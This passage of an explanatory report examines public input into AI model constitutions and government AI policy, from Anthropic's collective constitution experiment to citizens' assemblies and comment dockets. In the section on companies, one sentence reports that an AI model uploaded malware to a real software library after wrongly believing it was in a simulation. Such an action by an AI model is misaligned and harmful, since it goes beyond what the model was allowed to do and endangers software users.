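| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings work like chess ratings. The Anthropic version's 22-point lead, which was only just statistically significant, means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time.

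The models differed more in how they handled awkward questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model declined more often on questions of political opinion, in keeping with the public's request for an impartial chatbot. This made its answers two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum.

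The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. It didn't show that the model obeys each principle, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated this.

The method also provides no way to resolve conflicts between principles. The researchers' starting statements included one that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might offend, and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. Each is easy to support on its own, but they conflict when a user asks for a racist joke. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model. Statements that divided participants scored low and were dropped, so the constitution gave the least guidance on the questions where people disagreed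 most.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That overstates the problem, since the process required about 85% support in both groups, but the objection holds for minorities too small or scattered to form their own group. If 5% of participants are blind and vote together on how a chatbot should describe images, their votes will hardly affect the score.

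### What companies have changed

In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported one direct result of the experiment, a new principle on respect for disability rights. The company's current constitution, released in January 2026, has a different origin. According to Vice's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026), the philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, and four others contributed. Anthropic dropped its list of separate principles because it believes models need to understand the reasons behind their instructions.

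Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed Anthropic's 84-page constitution for Claude. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document is not a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed." *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes to the document.

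The new format makes the 2023 experiment harder to repeat, because a thousand people can't vote on an 84-page argument as easily as on one-line principles. They could still compare the answers models give under different versions of the text, which may be a better test.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people as a step toward broader public input. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The survey found that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI said it had adopted changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, puts the agreement at 80% and mentions new guidelines on political content.

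OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the data, because outsiders can check which disagreements it acted on. But OpenAI wrote the document and decided which disagreements deserved a change. Agreement with a finished text is also weak evidence that people would have written it. In the Anthropic experiment, people who started with a nearly blank page produced a constitution that shared only about half its ideas with Anthropic's own.

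OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of public feedback as a way "to help keep humanity in control." In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the new values and the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack, but does not describe a public survey. Companies disagree on questions that a survey could cover. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI, published in September 2026, rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic's constitution calls the company "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

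Public influence over these documents also matters only to the extent that models follow them. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he couldn't say Claude would follow its constitution "100 percent of the time." The Harvard Gazette reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real software library after wrongly concluding that it was on a simulated internet.

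### AI as a mediator

Polis counts votes on statements that people wrote separately, while the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, is designed to write one that a whole group can accept. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the draft with the best predicted rankings, and the system writes a revised version.

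Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants, in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterward. The researchers found that the revised statements reflected dissenting members' criticisms, not just the majority's view. They got similar results in an online assembly demographically representative of the UK.

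But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The participants also exchanged messages only with the machine, never with each other. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, similarly criticizes participation platforms in general as an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys rather than deliberation. People who deliberate give each other reasons, and may have to answer an objection they hadn't thought of. Habermas Machine participants see each other's reasons only if the machine includes them in its draft.

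In a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then met online three times. Some of the small groups had no facilitator, so residents ran the discussion themselves while software nudged people who hadn't spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a facilitator from the think tank that helped run the trial reports that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had been able to share their views. But one participant noticed two people who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous, and a good facilitator would probably have drawn them out.

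### Agents that stand in for people

A more radical idea is to let people send an AI agent to the discussion in their place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about an AI safety topic, then argues on that person's behalf in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate agent drafts and revises the policy.

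The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, using personas (invented people described by a language model). Every discussion ended at the earliest possible moment because the agents already agreed. General wording apparently makes agreement easy for AI agents, as it does for legislators. So the researchers switched to a task in which someone has to lose, dividing a budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

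The researchers measured an agent's influence by comparing the final budget with the one its persona wanted. They added up the differences, halved the sum and subtracted the result from 100. If a persona wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score is 80. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore get more than their share of influence over the budget, as confident speakers can in a town hall.

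The researchers then recruited Americans through an online survey platform, and 746 passed an attention check. Each took part in three processes: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

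Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure is the highest of several, and matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The reported effect sizes give about 58% when participants compared all three processes at the end, and only 40% for ratings made during the discussions. In the direct discussion, each participant spoke only with AIs, not with other citizens. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but nobody in the study had tried the human version.

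### Can simulated participants confer legitimacy?

An AI agent has the strongest claim to legitimacy when a real person has chosen and instructed it. People already let lawyers and elected representatives speak for them. Few citizens will ever attend a consultation on AI, so without an agent, most would have no say. Participants in the study mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, and they rated the agents' process about as fair as taking part themselves. An agent could also join a hundred discussions at once and learn technical material that its owner has no time to study.

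One objection to having agents deliberate for people is that people may change their own views less. Participants changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but the sessions were short, and changing your mind after hearing others is much of the point of deliberation. People may also feel fairly treated by a process that is unfair. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled," and 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

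The model that the agents run on can also skew their answers. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own leanings as a debate went on. If a company used agents running on its own model to consult the public about that model's rules, the results would partly reflect the model's leanings.

Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that agents could also discuss private information that companies and governments can't share with the public. For example, an agent could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. But the person it represents couldn't read that evidence, so she would have to trust the agent without being able to tell whether it had argued well, even though this is when the company has the most to hide.

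Invented personas have a much weaker claim to speak for the public than agents acting for real people. A persona can't consent to a rule or suffer from it, and nobody asked it to speak for them. Personas are useful for finding faults in a process, such as giving long messages more influence, before real people rely on it. A government that cited the personas' conclusions as public support would be making that support up. An agent acting for a real person could reasonably contribute to advice if that person can read what it said, correct it, and withdraw their support before the result counts. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

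### Testing a rule while writing it

Most of these methods ask people for opinions and leave it to someone else to turn them into rules. PolicyPad, a research tool, lets people write a rule for a model and see right away what the model does with it. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) first observed 19 workshops in which OpenAI and outside researchers worked with nine mental health experts on rules for a chatbot. The experts spent a lot of time on wording and couldn't find out whether their rules worked. One said that a rule that looks good may have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize."

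In PolicyPad, a small group edits a shared document of rules while a model follows the current draft. Each member can open example conversations, have the model answer again under the new rules, and continue a conversation to look for weaknesses. If the group edits one of the model's answers, the software suggests a rule that would produce answers more like the edited one.

Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tested PolicyPad in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes in a simpler editor that also let them question a model. The groups wrote 40 rules in PolicyPad that were new compared with existing documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's earlier constitution, and ten in the simpler editor. New rules made up 51.9% of those written in PolicyPad and 18.2% of those written in the simpler editor.

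Some of the rules were concrete enough that an engineer could quickly test a model against them. One group of lawyers wrote that the model should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted the model to ask which jurisdiction a user is in before giving a full answer. Mental health experts wanted the model to give crisis numbers to people in severe distress, with little other text.

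New rules aren't necessarily better. When experts rated policies from other groups in their field, they didn't find those from PolicyPad more important than the others or agree with them more. It was also hard to decide which rules were new. Two researchers made the final decisions after an AI had filtered the list, and at first they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). The groups also accepted every rule the software suggested, so some of the novelty may have come from the AI rather than the experts.

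The experts still disagreed about values, including whether a model should act like a therapist and, among the lawyers, whether it should suggest what a user should do next. Patients and clients should have a say in these questions too. Feng and colleagues would like to extend the method to people such as parents and workers, perhaps with many local groups whose drafts feed into larger ones. A citizens' panel could use a tool like this without learning how training works. Its members could read how a model answers a suicidal teenager under two rules and say which answer they would want their own child to get.

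### A citizens' council for model constitutions

All of these projects leave the final decision to the company. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving some of that power to a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. The council would choose three model constitutions, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Frazier expects few companies to give up the contracts, and thinks that private customers would also come to prefer models that meet the federal standard.

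The council would pick from constitutions submitted by AI companies, by nonprofit and university research groups, and by members of the public who gather 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's testing center, would check the submissions and evaluate how models trained on each one behave, but would not choose among them. The selected constitutions would last two years unless CAISI called the council back sooner because AI had changed. Later councils could keep, amend or replace them.

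Members would start with a three-month briefing, far more preparation than any of the panels on AI has had. That should be enough to learn what a constitution does in training and why a model may not follow it. They could also read several long documents, but reading wouldn't show them how much the documents affect a model's behavior. Two constitutions that sound alike can produce different behavior, as happened when a small change in emphasis changed the answer to the question about the moon landing. Two that sound different can also produce nearly the same model.

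To find out, someone would have to train models that differ only in their constitutions, as Anthropic did in 2023. CAISI is a small team that depends on companies for access to their models. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on each submission, but the results might not hold for the much stronger models the government would buy. Congress would have to pay for this work or require the companies to do it, and Frazier's sketch provides for neither. He is also more confident in constitutions than the evidence supports. He calls them "very effective," but Anthropic's own staff concede that Claude sometimes breaks its constitution.

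Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, with CAISI in a central role. As on any panel, critics of the companies should help choose what members hear.

The bigger weakness is that the council would choose among constitutions rather than write them. AI companies have philosophers on staff and models to test their drafts on, while a group of citizens would have to write a competing text and then find 100,000 people to sign it. The council might well end up choosing the documents of three large companies, which could then carry on as before with a new public endorsement. Frazier would let later councils amend the constitutions they inherit. Giving the first council the same power, and reserving one of the three places for a text that no AI company wrote, would make it harder for the companies to win by submitting what they already use.

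## Does public input change what governments decide?

Frazier's council would have real power over the rules for some AI models. Most people who give governments their views on AI have no such power, because officials invite comments or convene a panel and then decide for themselves.

Officials may read a public comment, answer it, adopt what it asks for, or decide differently because of it, and each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Suppose a draft rule requires developers to shut down a suspect model within an hour, and a hospital association asks for a day. An official might read the comment, and the agency might explain why it agrees or disagrees. Even if the final rule gives hospitals a day, the comment may have made no difference if the health department had already asked for the same thing.

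| Outcome | Evidence that would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials read the input | A summary that gets its details right | A count of comments, which shows only that they arrived |
| Officials answered it | A written reply to the specific point, with reasons | A reply written mainly to protect the decision in court |
| Officials adopted it | The draft and the final text, side by side | A change much smaller than the one requested |
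| It changed the result | Evidence of what officials would have done otherwise | A match between a request and a plan that already existed |

Evidence that shows whether public comments changed a decision is rare. Officials could produce some with little effort by writing down what they intend to do before they read the comments, then publishing that note with the final decision.

### What American agencies do with comments

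US agencies come close to this when they make binding rules, because they must publish a proposal before inviting comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies and final rules. They linked about 18% of the comments to a reply. Many comments are near-copies from organized campaigns, so grouping similar ones is more informative. Depending on the agency, between 27% and 87% of the groups got a reply. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

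Agencies also seem to use wording from some comments in their rules. They directly took up wording from 26% of the comments matched to provisions they added and 10.8% of those matched to provisions they modified. These percentages exclude comments on provisions that agencies left unchanged, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agency took it from a comment.

Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments in that study came with no change to the binding text. A duty to answer comments therefore often produces an answer without changing the rule. Love argues that agencies cite comments they reject to build a record that will hold up in court.

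*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer influence from adoption. It breaks 29 rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into more than 12,000 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Among obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Some rules may attract both more comments and more revision. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so the agency had other reasons for making changes.

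Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At a given length, businesses' comments contained less evidence than other groups', while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is some reassurance about what reaches officials in writing, but the study doesn't cover what companies tell them in meetings. It also leaves out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

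### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three government consultations on AI from 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national roadmap, and the United States about open-weight models.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
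| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Individuals (74%) | Academia (57.5%) |
| What officials did | Published a response that linked concerns to planned measures | Said they had listened, without showing what changed | Said the comments had improved the roadmap |

Colombia's ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. When they asked, the ministry replied that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. The ministry may well have read the comments, since there were only 73, but without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell whether it used them.

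The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Its report, published in July 2024, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Many commenters had wanted this, and the anonymous ones had argued strongly for open models. Some of them may have persuaded the agency, but the report doesn't show that they did.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. This seems too harsh for Australia. Its government also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of roundtables, and it explained how submissions had led to a modest result, a temporary group of experts to work on guardrails for AI.

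They also criticize all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of the population. In the United States, 1% would be more than three million people. A federal agency received about 25 million comments on internet regulation in 2017, but many came from mass campaigns, and few people would consider that a good example of public participation. It matters more whether officials hear from the people a policy will affect. The criticism holds up on this point, because none of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Colombia's ministry announced its own on social media only five days before the deadline.

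### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into President Trump's AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 comments in about five weeks and published them in April. The White House (2025) said the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI."

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments. Sixteen came from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from a broad category that included individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies outside technology. The researchers set aside 485 as off-topic or too vague. The companies mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society groups emphasized safety, civil liberties and accountability. Because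 the commenters selected themselves, the comments can't be a representative snapshot of American opinion, although the paper calls them one.

IAPP's *AI in every home* compares the plan released in July with comments from about 755 organizations. The plan included several things many of them had requested, such as AI education, more energy for data centers, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three of their most common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses.

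Copyright is the most striking omission from the plan, because nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had raised it. In his speech launching the plan, Trump said that enforcing copyright shouldn't go so far that it holds back innovation. The individuals didn't get what they wanted, but that doesn't mean officials ignored their comments, since a consultation isn't a vote and artists had strong reasons to organize. The office never had to explain why it disagreed, because the plan is advisory and the duty to answer significant comments applies to binding rules.

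The matches are no easier to interpret. Trump's January 2025 order had already made American dominance in AI the goal, so officials probably didn't need comments to think of data centers. IAPP also counts as one of the plan's new ideas an instruction to consider withholding some federal AI funding from states with obstructive AI rules. Yet Carvão and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google had asked in their comments for federal law to override state rules, so whether this part of the plan looks like a response to comments depends on whose comments you count. Even if you count the companies' comments, they may have been asking for something the White House already wanted, since it had supported an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

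California handled a much smaller consultation differently. In March 2025, a group of experts published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and received over 60 responses. The final version summarizes the criticism and explains how they dealt with it. Readers can compare the two versions and judge the explanation, which they can't do with the Action Plan.

### What happened to the panels' recommendations on AI?

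Citizens' panels give officials fewer and more considered proposals, so it should be easier to track what officials do with the proposals, but there has been little to track from the panels on AI.

The Belgian panel first met a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the AI Act, but nobody had asked it to discuss the Act, according to *Belgium’s Citizen Panel on AI promises much*. Its members presented their nine messages on May 25, 2024, four days after EU governments gave the Act their final approval. The Press Club in Brussels noted that the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment were not sufficiently reflected in EU policy, but by then it was too late to add them to the Act.

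According to the government's page *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the Belgian prime minister called the panel's work "an important first step" and said it was now up to politicians to continue it, but this didn't commit him to any specific action. The panel's messages would also have been hard to follow up, because the organizers had asked for a vision rather than specific measures. The panel's members can't show that they influenced anything the EU later does about deepfakes, and no official will have broken a promise if it does nothing more.

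Some other panels were not commissioned by a decision-maker. A nonprofit organized the British panel in 2023, so ministers didn't owe it a reply. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in an assembly run by two universities and wrote 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The European Commission did commission the EU panel that finished in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission has said that the panel's 23 recommendations will "inform" its work on democratic resilience, which doesn't commit it to adopting any of them.

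### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate came with a much stronger promise. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of protests that began over a planned rise in the carbon tax. About 150 people chosen by lot would propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice." Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to Parliament or directly into regulation. In return, he wanted the proposals written as legal text that was ready to become law.

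The convention met for nine months and cost €6.7 million. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) observed it from the inside. Their paper, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, describes how 19 technical experts and six legal experts helped the members turn their ideas into detailed measures. In June 2020 the members approved 149 of them. Macron accepted 146 a week later and rejected three: a 4% tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the Constitution.

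Accepting 98% of the proposals sounds like a triumph for participation. The counts of what the government then did are very different.

| Count | Adopted unchanged | Modified | Rejected or not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* | 20% | 51% | 29% |

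In *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies?*, the activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier found that the government had effectively implemented only 15 proposals, about a tenth of the total. This third count is close to Courant's figure in the first column.

Courant's count differs from that of Averchenkova's team partly because Courant counted while the main climate bill was still in Parliament, and the later count includes four more years of laws and decrees. The rest of the gap probably depends on what counts as a modified proposal. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in four hours. The law that passed in July 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. Some people could count this as adopting the proposal in modified form, while others could say the government gutted it.

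The government's count of the measures it had carried out was generous. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, lists 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully carried out but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where they belonged. One was support for compostable packaging, but the government's evidence of progress included €80 million for a different purpose, helping towns collect organic waste.

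In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's follow-up and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Some of the lowest grades were for its handling of the best-known proposals. Natura Sciences reports that members gave it 2.7 on "ecocide," which the convention wanted to make a serious crime and the government turned into a lesser offense. About 20 members gave zeros in many of the votes regardless of what the advisers had told them about progress, so part of the low average was a protest. The convention's members gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.7 out of 10 for their ability to improve democracy.

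Averchenkova and colleagues have the best evidence that the convention made a difference. Several of its recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met, so it is hard to argue that the government was already planning them. The researchers also found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation. The government seems to have chosen the proposals that suited it, but the members had given it more options.

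Public input also had more influence in the French case than in most. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by the British research center CAST, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy so far. It suggests that governments may struggle to fit the assemblies' recommendations into their usual policymaking.

### Participation as cover

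Some critics think this record reflects officials' intentions as well as the difficulty of the task. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programs, made the classic version of this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation, because officials use them to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what she called tokenism, because people can speak but nobody has to act on what they say. Citizens have a real share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

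By her standard, almost everything in this section is tokenism. On a similar scale that practitioners use today, the three consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied got no further than consulting people and acknowledging their comments. The French convention came closer to partnership while its members were drafting, but moved away from it once ministers took over the text.

Mona Sloane and three co-authors applied the criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), where they warned of "participation washing." An organization can hold workshops with the people its system will affect, call the system participatory, and still build what it had already planned. Sloane and her co-authors add that AI already depends heavily on people who participate without being asked, such as users who label images while trying to prove they are human. They want developers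 to recognize these contributions as work.

To show that a consultation was cover, a critic needs evidence that officials had already made up their minds. Colombia's timetable is suggestive, since the ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and the final version six days after it closed. But the ministry had consulted academics and industry leaders before that, so the draft may have changed little because the people most likely to comment had already shaped it. That would still be a problem for people who weren't consulted early, though it wouldn't quite be deception.

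Defenders of weak processes reply that public input can do some good even when officials don't have to follow it. Comments can tell officials things they didn't know. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A published record also lets outsiders see what a government chose to leave out, as IAPP did with the Action Plan. Participation can also lead people to stay politically active. Members of the French convention founded an association to monitor what the government did with their work, and at least six joined political parties and ran for office.

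This reply is convincing for processes that leave a public record, but less so for a closed workshop with no published summary. The organizer can still boast about holding the workshop, while participants have no public record to use against the organizer. People who feel used by a weak process may also not come back. On average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation.

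Arnstein's ladder can also mislead, because a higher rung is not always better. Voters can't remove an assembly chosen by lot. The French members could have asked for a referendum on many of their measures but voted not to. Some later regretted this, according to Courant, who thinks voters would have approved almost all of the proposals.

### When does input seem to matter?

Public input appears more likely to change what governments decide when it is tied to a live decision. Giraudet and colleagues note that Ireland's citizens' assemblies on subjects such as same-sex marriage and abortion led to three referendums, and that voters agreed with the assembly in two of them. The French convention led to a bill, while the Belgian panel on AI, which was not tied to a decision, led to a ceremony. But these are only a handful of cases, and governments choose which questions to hand over. A government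 already prepared to change marriage law is more likely to convene an assembly on it and to act on the answer.

Timing matters partly because input can come too late to have any effect. The Belgian panel, for example, couldn't alter an act that governments had already approved. It is much less clear how early input needs to arrive. American agencies ask for comments on complete drafts and still revise a good deal of them. Participants in the EU's code of practice could respond to several drafts, and critics secured some changes in the last one. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same comments would achieve more if they arrived before the first draft.

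A duty to reply in writing seems to get people answers more often than it changes decisions. Courts can overrule American agencies for ignoring significant comments, and the agencies answer a large share of the distinct points people raise. But Love's figures show that most of their citations of comments come with no change to the rule. The duty mainly gives people reasons they can dispute. In France, Macron promised a great deal with the phrase "without filter," but he did not say who would judge whether a modified proposal still counted. Giraudet and colleagues recommend telling members in advance how the government will follow up on their proposals. A more modest promise with a deadline, such as a written answer to every recommendation within six months, might have caused less bitterness.

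Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded more to detailed recommendations than to general ones. The former EPA regulators' preference for data and technical recommendations is consistent with this. Neither finding proves that adding detail makes a proposal more successful. The French members may have written more detail on subjects where their expert advisers already had workable ideas, which would have been easier to adopt anyway. Specific proposals are also easier to count as adopted than vague ones. But detail is useful however the government responds, because it lets people see when the government has refused their proposals. The French members needed 25 technical and legal experts to write in such detail, and a government that wants usable advice on AI could provide the same help.
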